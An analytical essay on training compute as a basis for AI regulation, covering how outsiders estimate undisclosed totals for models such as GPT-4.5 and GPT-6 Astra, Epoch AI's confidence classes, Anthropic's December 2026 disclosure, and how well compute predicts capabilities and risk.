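In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that training compute is the best available measure for deciding which models deserve closer scrutiny. A regulator can apply it early, because a developer has to plan and reserve its chips before training starts, while test results require a trained model. Compute is also quantifiable, and outsiders can check it against evidence such as chip records. Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators update the compute thresholds and use other measures alongside them.

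The invented example is a fair objection to the claim that a compute figure is hard to dispute. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but lawyers and engineers can argue about what to count for any model near the threshold. Epoch AI and its co-writers add that the disputed items are growing as developers make more use of distillation, synthetic data and reward models. They also point out that a FLOP of reasoning training can improve a model far more than a FLOP of pretraining, and no choice of what to count would fix that. Google DeepMind has an interest here, since it develops models that these rules cover.

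For most models, the choice of definition won't change whether they exceed a compute threshold. The two definitions in the example differ by 21 percent, which equals six or seven weeks of growth if training compute rises four- to fivefold a year. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 94 times the EU's threshold, so no reasonable exclusion would bring it below. The disputes mainly concern companies well behind the leaders, and these companies may also have the least money for lawyers.

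Better rules could settle many of the questions about which computation to count. Article 53 of the AI Act already lets the Commission adopt binding methods for calculating compute, so that providers' records are comparable and can be checked. A binding method would also help outsiders if regulators published the totals. It would have to change as training changes, because a fixed list of what counts gives developers near a threshold a reason to move compute into whatever the list leaves out. Distillation is the most obvious way to do this, since a company can train one very large teacher model and then release student models whose own totals are small.

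## How reliable are the figures for models whose developers publish none?

Outsiders who don't know a model's parameter and token counts have to estimate its training compute from its developer's chips and spending, from similar models, or from its test scores. A good estimate is probably within a factor of two or three of the true figure, while a poor one could be 30 times too high or too low.

### Chips, dates and spending

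A large training run needs a large data centre, which is hard to hide. In an analysis of OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and another analyst's estimate to work out how many chips OpenAI had for GPT-4.5. It settled on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, running for 90 to 165 days, and thought each range had an 80 percent chance of containing the true value.

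Epoch AI used these inputs to estimate a cost, but they also give a FLOP total. With the H100's 16-bit peak speed and utilization of 30 to 50 percent, the two extremes are

40,000 chips × 90 days × 86,400 seconds × (9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s) × 0.3 = 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP

and

100,000 chips × 165 days × 86,400 seconds × (9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s) × 0.5 = 7.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

The three inputs are unlikely to all be at their lowest or all at their highest. If their errors are independent, the 80 percent range narrows to about 1.4 × 10^26 to 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP. That is less than a factor of two either side of the middle, which is good for a model whose developer published no total. But the whole range would move if the estimate is based on the wrong data centre, or if OpenAI used only part of the site or a second one as well.

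Spending figures are less useful. Journalists saw documents that OpenAI had shown to investors in September 2024, which put the year's spending at $3 billion for training compute and $1.8 billion for running models. Another $1 billion was one year's share of research compute costs spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, for a total of $2 billion, and added this to the training figure because nobody outside OpenAI knew how the company separated research from training. At $2 per H100-hour and 40 percent utilization, the resulting $5 billion would buy about 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP, some 14 times the middle estimate for GPT-4.5. A company's spending therefore gives an upper limit on what it could have trained in a year, but the limit is very loose for any single model, and in this case it is also approximate because the documents included projections for the last quarter of 2024.

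For OpenAI's other models of the period, Epoch AI worked with ranges of FLOP:

| Model | 10th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10^24 | 10^25 |
| Sora Turbo (generates video) | 10^24 | 10^26 |
| o1, o3 and related reasoning models | 1% of the base model's compute | 30% of the base model's compute |

The range for Sora Turbo spans a factor of 100. For the reasoning models, Epoch AI also had to assume which base models OpenAI started from.

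### Estimating compute from benchmark scores

When there is little evidence about a model's size, data or hardware, Epoch AI may use its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The method has five steps:

1. Collect scores on many benchmarks for models with known training compute, such as Meta's Llama 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 4.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve that gives the score as a function of training compute. The curve is flat at the bottom, where models mostly fail, and flat again near the maximum score.
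3. Take the score of the model with unknown compute, find where the curve reaches that score, and read off the compute.
4. Repeat the fit with some of the scores held out, to check that the estimates remain reasonable.
5. Combine the result with any other evidence, such as the number of chips that the developer owns.

An invented benchmark shows how the third step works. Suppose the fitted curve is

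score = 100 / (1 + e^(−1.5 × (log₁₀ C − 24.5))).

A model that scores 50 percent would then have used about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and one that scores 80 percent about 2.7 × 10^25. Two extra points raise the estimate by 13 percent near the middle of the curve, but more than double it between 95 and 97 percent. A benchmark that the best models have nearly solved is therefore almost useless for estimating their compute, which is one reason to use many benchmarks.

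The method also assumes that the undisclosed model gained as much from each FLOP as the models used to fit the curve. To reduce this problem, Epoch AI fitted the curves only to models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family when it estimated the training compute of the leading language models of 2024. A suitable comparison group is harder to assemble in 2026 because few leading developers publish their compute totals.

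Estimating compute from benchmark scores could go badly wrong for reasoning models. In December 2026, Anthropic published scores on its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the release, gives 127 for GPT-4o, 137 for GPT-4.5 and 142.5 for o1. Epoch AI's ranges put o1's compute at no more than 1.3 times GPT-4o's total, or about 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the likely range for GPT-4.5. The scores alone would suggest that o1 used more compute than GPT-4.5, because the reinforcement learning that turned a base model into o1 raised its scores far more than its compute.

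Benchmark scores are safer to use for finding models to examine more closely. To list models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI searched for any that scored at least as well as the weakest of GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra, then estimated the compute of each. It treated those three as known to exceed 10^25 FLOP, although its figure for GPT-4 is an estimate from outside OpenAI.

### Why these estimates can't show that compute predicts scores

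Suppose a company trains a model on 3 × 10^25 FLOP with unusually good methods, and it scores 90 percent on the invented benchmark. On the curve, 90 percent corresponds to 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the estimate is about three times the true figure. If someone uses this estimate to add the model to a chart of scores against compute, its point will land exactly on the curve whatever the true figure is, because the estimate came from the curve.

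Adding models this way makes the relation between compute and scores look tighter without any new measurement of compute. It also hides algorithmic progress, since a better method appears in the data as extra FLOP. Epoch AI therefore tells users to leave these estimates out of any analysis of how benchmark scores relate to compute. Its database has a field for how it obtained each figure, so the estimates are easy to remove. Removing them shrinks the sample and excludes models from developers that disclose little.

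### Three classes of confidence

Epoch AI gives each estimate one of three labels, each with a 90 percent confidence interval. The last column shows the interval for an estimate of 10^26 FLOP.

| Class | Interval | Typical basis | Range for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within 3 times | Published details, perhaps with utilization assumed | 3.3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 |
| Likely | Within 10 times | A detailed leak, an engineer's remark on a podcast or the size of a data centre | 10^25 to 10^27 |
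| Speculative | Within about 31 times | Similar models, or plausible guesses at training time and hardware | 3.2 × 10^24 to 3.1 × 10^27 |

If the labels are right, about nine in ten true values should fall inside these ranges. Hardly anyone can check, because the developers keep the true values secret.

The label describes whichever is least certain of a model's training compute, number of parameters and dataset size. A model with a fairly good compute estimate can therefore have a low-confidence label because Epoch AI had to guess its number of parameters.

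### GPT-4

Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of a Speculative estimate. OpenAI published neither the hardware nor the training time, so Epoch AI estimated both from second-hand reports. Its figure is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the Speculative interval runs from 6.5 × 10^23 to 6.2 × 10^26. The low end is about twice GPT-3's training compute, and the high end is well above the likely range for GPT-4.5.

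That interval is probably too wide. For GPT-4o, a later model whose compute OpenAI also kept secret, Epoch AI used a range whose ends differ by a factor of five, while the ends of a Speculative interval differ by a factor of nearly 1,000. Epoch AI has only three classes, so it has to group fairly well-supported estimates with very weak ones. Still, people often quote the GPT-4 figure without a range, and it is too uncertain to settle questions that depend on a factor of two, such as whether GPT-4 exceeded the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

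### GPT-6 Astra

Our World in Data announced GPT-6 Astra's figure of about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, the highest in the database, with no range, confidence class or method. It is an outside estimate, since OpenAI hasn't reported a total, but some facts about the hardware are public. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive as putting the number at "~100K+" of its Grace Blackwell chips. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. (The article's text turns Huang's figure into 100,000 server racks. Each of those racks holds 72 GPUs, so a reader who took this literally would overestimate the hardware 72-fold.)

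With the 16-bit peak speed used for Beam's Blackwell chips and 40 percent utilization, 100,000 chips would perform

100,000 × (2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s) × 86,400 seconds × 0.4 = 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP per day.

They would reach 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP in about 121 days, which is an ordinary length for a run of this kind. The estimate is therefore consistent with what Huang and Brockman said, though Epoch AI may have calculated it another way.

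By Epoch AI's definitions, the estimate should be rated Likely or Speculative. The chip count comes from people who would know, but it is vague, and OpenAI hasn't published the training time, the utilization or the number format. In the definitions that Our World in Data reproduces, a "vague but trustworthy source" supports a Likely rating, while Epoch AI's documentation classes guesses at the training time and hardware as Speculative.

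| Class, if it applies | Low end (FLOP) | High end (FLOP) | Time to reach the high end with 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 9.4 × 10^25 | 9.4 × 10^27 | 3.3 years |
| Speculative | 3.0 × 10^25 | 2.9 × 10^28 | 10 years |

The high ends are impossible for a run of this size. The low ends are implausible too, because a company is unlikely to assemble 100,000 chips for a run of 4 to 12 days. If training lasted two to six months at 20 to 50 percent utilization, the total would be between 2.3 × 10^26 and 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP. Training in 8-bit numbers or with many more chips could raise the total. So the published figure is probably within a factor of about four of the true value, a much smaller error than either of the two classes suggests.

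OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which EU law requires, states that the model is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one. Estimates of its training compute therefore don't need to include the compute used to train a previous base model.

Comparisons between models are less certain than the individual estimates. GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute is 47 times GPT-4's. If both estimates were labelled Speculative and their errors were independent, the 90 percent interval for that ratio would run from about one third to 6,000. The labels alone would therefore not rule out that GPT-4 used more compute, though nobody believes it did and the hardware evidence is against it.

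### What companies disclose

Half of notable models have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) describes a timeline of leading models in which no figure comes from a developer and almost every model from the past year lacks even a rough estimate.

The seven highest estimates all belong to models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. These companies may train the largest models, or outsiders may have found too little evidence to estimate equally large models from other developers.

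Ritchie works at Our World in Data, which called on AI companies on 7 December 2026 to publish the training compute of their models. *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, with Ritchie and Esteban Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) argues, as *Please Report Your Compute* did, that people need the figures to separate the effects of better methods from those of more training. It adds that shortages of chips and electricity could slow the growth of compute but would limit better methods much less, so governments may have little time to react if methods account for most of AI's progress. It also notes that companies already have these numbers and wouldn't need to build a reporting system first.

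The practical point is strong. The argument about progress is also sound, but totals for final runs would answer only part of the question, because companies find better methods by running experiments, which also take compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* may help, since it proposes that developers publish how they allocate their compute and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation.

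Even inconsistent disclosures from developers would be a large improvement, especially if each company explained what it had counted. Kevin Lacker, a reader of Ritchie's summary, objected that companies would count FLOP in different ways, and they probably would. But two definitions gave totals that differed by only 21 percent for the hypothetical project near the EU's threshold, while a Speculative estimate can be off by a factor of 31.

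Companies have seldom explained their silence in detail. The reason they usually give is competition, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. A rival that knew a model's training compute could compare it with the model's abilities and judge how efficient the developer's methods were. Secrecy also extends to other training data. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss in response to a similar release from OpenAI, and noted that labs rarely share such figures. (This is Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 scaling-law study and now Anthropic's chief science officer.)

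### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

On 4 December, the day Kaplan's article appeared, Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's Claude models. McCandlish co-founded Anthropic and was Kaplan's co-author in 2020. He said that "Most of the Claude models we released this year" used less than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases far less, including some that had "pushed the frontier of capabilities". He accepted that saying so put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, but thought the issue had become too important for the company to keep the information secret.

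According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish confirmed on X that the total includes post-training and reinforcement learning. A figure for pretraining alone could have left out a large amount of compute. The reported clarification doesn't cover generating synthetic data or running a teacher model, so the total may not match the European Commission's definition.

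The statement is also narrower than some readers assumed. When backslashN applied it to Anthropic's frontier models in general, Vladimir Nesov, a commenter who often estimates the size of undisclosed models, replied that McCandlish had said "most" and had referred to released models. The largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could therefore have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and Nesov thinks Opus 5.5 probably did. The statement also leaves out the three unreleased models in Anthropic's loss data. It gives only an upper limit for the models it covers, not a total for each.

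Anthropic has some incentive to make this claim, because using little compute suggests that its methods are good. McCandlish said he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he conceded that Anthropic can't see their data. But he used the figures to argue for stricter rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the compute threshold for large developers from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, and he expects this to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. A company trying to escape regulation would be unlikely to make that argument, so the statement seems credible.

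### How earlier estimates compare

Nesov had published an estimate that McCandlish's statement can test. He had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, partly by working back from the cost of running them and Anthropic's profit margins. After the statement, he revised several inputs at once:

| Input | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
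| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Utilization when running the model | 60–70% | about 40% |
| **Training compute, from 6ND** | **3.0 × 10^26 FLOP** | **7.3 × 10^25 FLOP** |

If the Opus 4 models are among those below 10^26 FLOP, as Nesov now thinks, his earlier guess was at least three times too high. That is respectable for an estimate based on prices, and well within the range Epoch AI allows for a "Likely" estimate. His revised guess is less reliable than its detail makes it seem, because he changed four inputs to fit a single new fact, and many other combinations would have fitted it equally well.

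Extending the growth trend would have given less accurate estimates. Fourfold annual growth from GPT-4 in March 2023 gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for March 2026, at least 13 times too high for most of the year's Claude models. The trend describes the models with the most training compute, so it shouldn't be used this way, but the mistake is easy to make with a company whose models are among the most capable.

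Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. It expected such projections to undercount as a threshold fell further behind the leading models, because fewer of the models just above it would be notable or well documented. McCandlish's statement suggests that this projection may instead be too high, since some leading models turned out not to reach the threshold. Anthropic is only one developer, though, so the projection could still be right.

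Both the price-based guess and the extrapolated trend were too high. An estimate based on benchmark scores would probably have been too high as well, because an efficient developer can reach the same scores with less compute. If other companies have made similar gains in efficiency, many outside estimates for recent models may also be too high. GPT-6 Astra's figure is less prone to this error because it comes from a count of chips, which doesn't depend on how much the model learned from each FLOP.

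## How well does training compute predict what a model can do?

Training compute predicts a model's abilities well when one developer scales up a fixed recipe. But people mostly use published totals to compare models from different companies and years, where compute predicts abilities much less well.

### Forecasts within one recipe

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known forecast of this kind. OpenAI fitted a scaling law to models that used the same methods as GPT-4 and at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the company used the law to predict the model's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which it had kept out of the training data. The prediction was very accurate.

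A low loss on code doesn't guarantee that a model can write a working program, so OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. The pass rate for a problem is the share of the model's attempts that work. The average of −log(pass rate) fell roughly as a power law with compute, and OpenAI extrapolated this trend from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They excluded the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, which is the one shown in the published chart. It was almost as accurate for the other groups, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

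OpenAI recorded these coding forecasts before training finished, so they are better evidence than a curve drawn afterwards. But the report gives no error figures, and its charts set GPT-4's compute to 1 without saying how many FLOP that was. The forecasts also leave out problems that small models almost never solve, because pass rates near zero are too hard to measure, and those are the problems a forecaster would most like to know about. Some abilities did not follow the pattern. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

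For published errors, a better source is Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. At Apple, they ran 130 training experiments with one recipe and tested the models on twelve benchmarks. For models with 20 training tokens per parameter, they fitted

−log(accuracy) = A / C^α,

with separate constants for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests they first rescaled the scores so that guessing counted as zero.

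An invented benchmark shows what this formula implies. If accuracy is 37 percent at 10^21 FLOP and α is 0.3, the curve is S-shaped:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10^19 | 2% |
| 10^20 | 14% |
| 10^21 | 37% |
| 10^22 | 61% |
| 10^23 | 78% |
| 10^24 | 88% |

Ten times the compute adds 24 points in the middle of the curve but only about 10 at either end.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the constants to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). They also tried the more common method of predicting the loss first and then the score from the loss, and found it less accurate because the errors of the two steps add up.

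These are good forecasts over a short distance. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so a factor of 6.7 is a little more than one year's growth. The fit also left out runs that scored less than five points above guessing, where results are noisiest. David Owen had the same difficulty in his 2024 study. He found benchmark performance moderately predictable from compute, but especially hard to forecast before models reached the steep part of the curve, according to a summary by Ho, Denain and colleagues in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).

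Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) are more pessimistic in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They reanalysed existing data on how task scores change with pretraining loss and found a close fit to a simple linear law in only 39 percent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* lists the ways scores can depart from a steady trend: some abilities appear suddenly, some scores fall as models grow, and some fall and then recover.

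The two results are compatible. Krajewski and colleagues fitted a flexible curve to results on twelve popular benchmarks from one training recipe, while Lourie and colleagues pooled many experiments and checked whether a straight line fit. A developer can therefore expect to forecast its average score on familiar tests about one model generation ahead. It has much less reason to trust a forecast for a single new task, especially one its current models always fail.

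### Comparing models from different developers

To test compute across companies, researchers need a measure of ability that covers old and new models and doesn't itself depend on compute. Ho and colleagues, working at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, built one from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty))),

where each model has one capability, each benchmark has one difficulty, and s sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The fitting program finds all these numbers together. Because most models took several tests, it can place two models on the same scale even if they never took the same one. Epoch AI's capabilities index is a rescaled version.

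Zero on the scale is the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year.

| Model | Capability |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 |
| o1 (high reasoning setting) | 2.28 |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning setting) | 2.65 |

Ho and colleagues then compared capability with training compute, using

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b.

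The slope k measures how much a developer gains from more compute, and b reflects the quality of its methods and data. One estimate of k uses three of Meta's Llama families, each made up of models that differ in size but share a training recipe. The other uses every model with a compute estimate.

| Models | Slope k | Gain from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.41 |
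| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 0.39 |
| All models with compute estimates | 0.22 | 0.51 |

The slope for all models is steeper because models trained with more compute also tend to be newer and use better methods, so it includes some of the gains from those methods. The family slope is therefore better for estimating what Meta would have gained from a larger Llama run. The steeper slope may be better for guessing which of two unfamiliar models is more capable when only their training compute is known.

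The family slope is the cleaner measurement, but it is based on only twelve models from one company, and Llama 3.1 gives a much lower value than the other two families, which Ho and colleagues couldn't explain. A single number also hides specialisation. Claude models did better than their capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images.

Individual models can fall far from either line. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and used around a fifth of the training compute. Based on the family slope, GPT-5 should have scored about 0.27 units lower than Grok 4, but it scored 0.14 higher. If methods alone explained the gap between the expected and actual results, OpenAI's methods would have to give the same advantage over xAI's as using about 11 times as much compute.

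Compute is a better predictor of the best result that anyone has reached. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied thousands of models with published weights, many of them fine-tuned from the same base models. For each of six benchmarks, they drew a curve meant to sit above 98 percent of models at any given amount of pretraining compute. They fitted the curve to models from one period and checked whether it was still above about 98 percent of models in the next.

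On four benchmarks, the share stayed within two percentage points of the target. The curves also held up on about 2,400 further models released up to March 2026. The main exception was a set of hard mathematics problems, where the curve kept moving up.

The effect of time is clearest among models of the same size. From the earliest to the latest models in the data, the estimated highest score that a model with 13 billion parameters could reach rose from 3 to 94 percent on the mathematics test. On MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, it rose from 15 to 52 percent, and larger models stayed ahead. Among models from different periods, training compute therefore predicts knowledge much better than mathematical ability.

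The two-point result is less impressive than it sounds, though, because almost any high line will have most models beneath it. A flat line that ignored compute missed its target by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the compute curve. On a stricter measure of fit, using compute reduced the error on later models by about a fifth.

### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lowers the training compute needed to reach a given performance. Because of it, the same number of FLOP produces better performance in a later year than in an earlier one. Effective compute is meant to correct for this by multiplying training compute by a factor that represents the improvement in methods.

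Suppose the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months. Two years contain three such periods, so the need falls to

1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8.

A model trained on 10^25 FLOP in 2026 would then match one trained on 8 × 10^25 FLOP with 2024 methods. The larger figure is the 2026 model's effective compute in 2024 terms.

The eight-month rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which used more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. Its researchers, also led by Anson Ho, took Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula and let each parameter and each training token count for more with every passing year. They then looked for the rates that best explained the models' losses on two standard collections of text. The rates for parameters and data combine like this:

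1/T(compute) = 1/T(parameters) + 1/T(data),

where each T is a doubling time. If the value of a parameter doubled every 24 months and that of a token every 12, the value of compute would double every 8.

The preferred estimate was that progress doubles what a FLOP can achieve every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Two years of progress would therefore make one new FLOP equivalent to about 3 old FLOP at the slow end of that interval and about 40 at the fast end.

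Ho and colleagues revised the rate in 2025 with their capability scale. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With the family slope, that is worth

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

times as much compute each year. The slope for all models gives only 2.7 times. It credits more of the improvement to compute, so it leaves less for methods to explain.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Value of the same FLOP after two years |
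|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.7× (1.8–6.4×) | 7× |
| Ho and colleagues, slope from Llama families | 6× (1–50×) | 34× |
| Ho and colleagues, slope from all models | 2.7× (1.1–6.5×) | 7× |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1× | 4× |

The match between the two figures of 2.7 only weakly supports that value, because Ho and colleagues consider the slope for all models biased. They also looked directly for later models that reached the same capability with less compute. The compute needed fell between 2-fold and 400-fold a year, depending on the level of capability. Comparing a single pair of models can mislead even more. If the fivefold difference between Grok 4 and GPT-5 reflected a month of progress, methods would be improving by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, a year.

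Algorithmic progress is hard to measure partly because developers adopted better methods and more compute at the same time, so the data can't easily separate their effects. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a 2025 analysis by Parker Whitfill, which found that correcting for this kind of bias might cut the 2024 estimate of total progress, 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, by about a factor of ten. That correction would lengthen the average halving time only from about seven and a half months to about ten, because a modest error in the rate compounds into a very large error over a decade.

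These rates also don't separate better algorithms from better data. This may not matter when comparing models, since both get more capability from each FLOP, but a rival that copies a published method won't necessarily get the same gain, because some of it may have come from the data.

### Improvements that grow with scale

All of these rates are based on the assumption that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues) tested this by removing modern features from a small transformer one at a time and measuring how much extra compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most features saved less than half the compute. The improvements, including the change from an older LSTM network, also overlapped. Multiplying their separate effects predicted a 21.7-fold saving, but the combined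 saving was only 7.9-fold.

They then compared transformers with LSTMs at several sizes. To reach a fairly high loss, which small runs can achieve, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and to reach a lower loss it needed 29 times as much. The transformer's loss falls along a steeper power law, so its advantage keeps growing as compute increases.

To see why, suppose that the part of the loss that training can remove falls as C^−0.075 for an old method and C^−0.1 for a new one. The new method then needs compute proportional to the old method's C^0.75 to reach the same loss. The factor by which it reduces compute therefore grows as C^0.25, so it becomes ten times larger when the old method's compute is 10,000 times larger. If the exponents were equal, this factor would be the same at every scale.

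The researchers extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold from algorithmic progress since 2012. They attributed a 352-fold gain to the switch from LSTMs to transformers and a 3.7-fold gain to Hoffmann and colleagues' better split between parameters and data. Both gains depend on scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total might be only about 20-fold, so a university group with a few chips got far less from the decade's progress than a large company did.

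The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline model. As training compute grows, mixture-of-experts transformers improve by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases with compute. Their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold, so they show no yearly improvement against that baseline. A table that used one yearly multiplier to convert all training compute since 2012 into "2026 FLOP" would therefore be wrong for most of the models in it.

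This argument is persuasive in principle, but the numbers are uncertain. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the estimate for 2023 extrapolates far beyond that size. Kaplan and colleagues got their exponent wrong because of errors that mattered most in small models, and the same could happen here. Few people have tried to scale LSTMs well, so better settings might narrow the gap. Even when the researchers changed the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, the improvements that depend on scale still accounted for most of the gain.

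In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought accepts that many improvements depend on scale, but thinks this distorts recent estimates only slightly. He asks how fast AI could improve if it automated its own research while the supply of chips stayed fixed. This question raises the same measurement problem, which he illustrates with invented numbers.

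Suppose a company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Its old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the new methods seem about 3.3 times as efficient. Part of that gain may exist only because the 2026 run was larger. To check, the company can train a model with 10^25 FLOP using the new methods and estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed to match it. If they would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the new methods are 2.5 times as efficient at the 2025 level of compute.

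Davidson guesses that companies measure progress over intervals so short that compute grows too little to inflate the result much. That is plausible for one company comparing this year's methods with last year's. It helps much less with a public database, where models may be ten years and many orders of magnitude of compute apart. Outsiders also can't do his calculation, because it requires a company's private scaling curves, which he asks companies to publish.

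### Reinforcement learning and computation during use

In 2023, pretraining seemed to explain most of what a model could do. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's base model did as well on multiple-choice exams, on average, as the version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reasoning models changed this because they gain much of their ability from reinforcement learning after pretraining and from extra computation on each answer.

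OpenAI's o1 shows how far reasoning can move a model from the compute trend. Epoch AI estimates that o1 took at most 1.3 times GPT-4o's training compute, but at its high reasoning setting it scores 0.51 units higher. Based on the slope for all models, achieving that gain through pretraining alone would take 10 times as much compute, or 21 times based on the slope for the Llama families. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a 2025 estimate by Anson Ho and Arden Berg that also equates the gain from reasoning with using about ten times the pretraining compute.

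GPT-5 scores 0.56 units higher than GPT-4.5, about a year's progress for the best models, even though its final training run took less compute. Ranking the two by training compute would put them in the wrong order. But GPT-5, unlike GPT-4.5, reasons before it answers, so the comparison mixes the effects of better training and more computation during use.

Training after pretraining helps with some tasks more than others. Zhang and colleagues compared base models with the best versions people had made from similar amounts of pretraining. The base models were already close to the best versions on MMLU-Pro, but far below them on mathematics and following instructions. This fits the earlier difference between knowledge and mathematics. A model has to learn most of its facts in pretraining, but later training can greatly improve how it uses them.

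The simplest way to use extra computation after training is to let the model try a problem several times and count a success if any attempt works. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the pass rate Q on coding problems to

log(−log Q) = log A + α log C + β log n + δ (log C × log n),

where C is training compute and n is the number of attempts. The last term lets the two kinds of computation interact. Without it, doubling the attempts would reduce −log Q by the same proportion for every model. In their data, extra attempts helped models with more training compute more.

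The formula, fitted to runs below 6 × 10^21 FLOP with up to 32 attempts, predicted the remaining results with an average error of 2.8 percentage points. Training compute can therefore still help predict coding scores when the number of attempts is known. A published score that doesn't state how much the model could write, or how often it could try, leaves out one of the two inputs. The formula covers repeated attempts at programs that a computer can check, so it may not apply to a model that writes one very long chain of reasoning.

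### Compute as a proxy for risk

Regulators use training compute to predict how much harm a model could do, which is even less directly tied to compute than a test score is. Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, asked in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) whether bigger models are always better and whether a model's risks really change at a particular amount of compute. She called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", as quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

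The same paper lists ways in which a model can become more dangerous without crossing a threshold. Its users can use more computation for each answer, its developer can distil it from a larger model, or someone can fine-tune it, typically with less than 1 percent of the pretraining compute. In a guide for policymakers that drew on Hooker's essay, Cohere (2024) warned that models above a threshold may be no riskier than those below it, and that focusing on models above the threshold could divert safety staff from harms that are already happening. It suggested thresholds that change over time and clearer rules for counting FLOP. Cohere develops models, so it has an interest in how governments regulate them.

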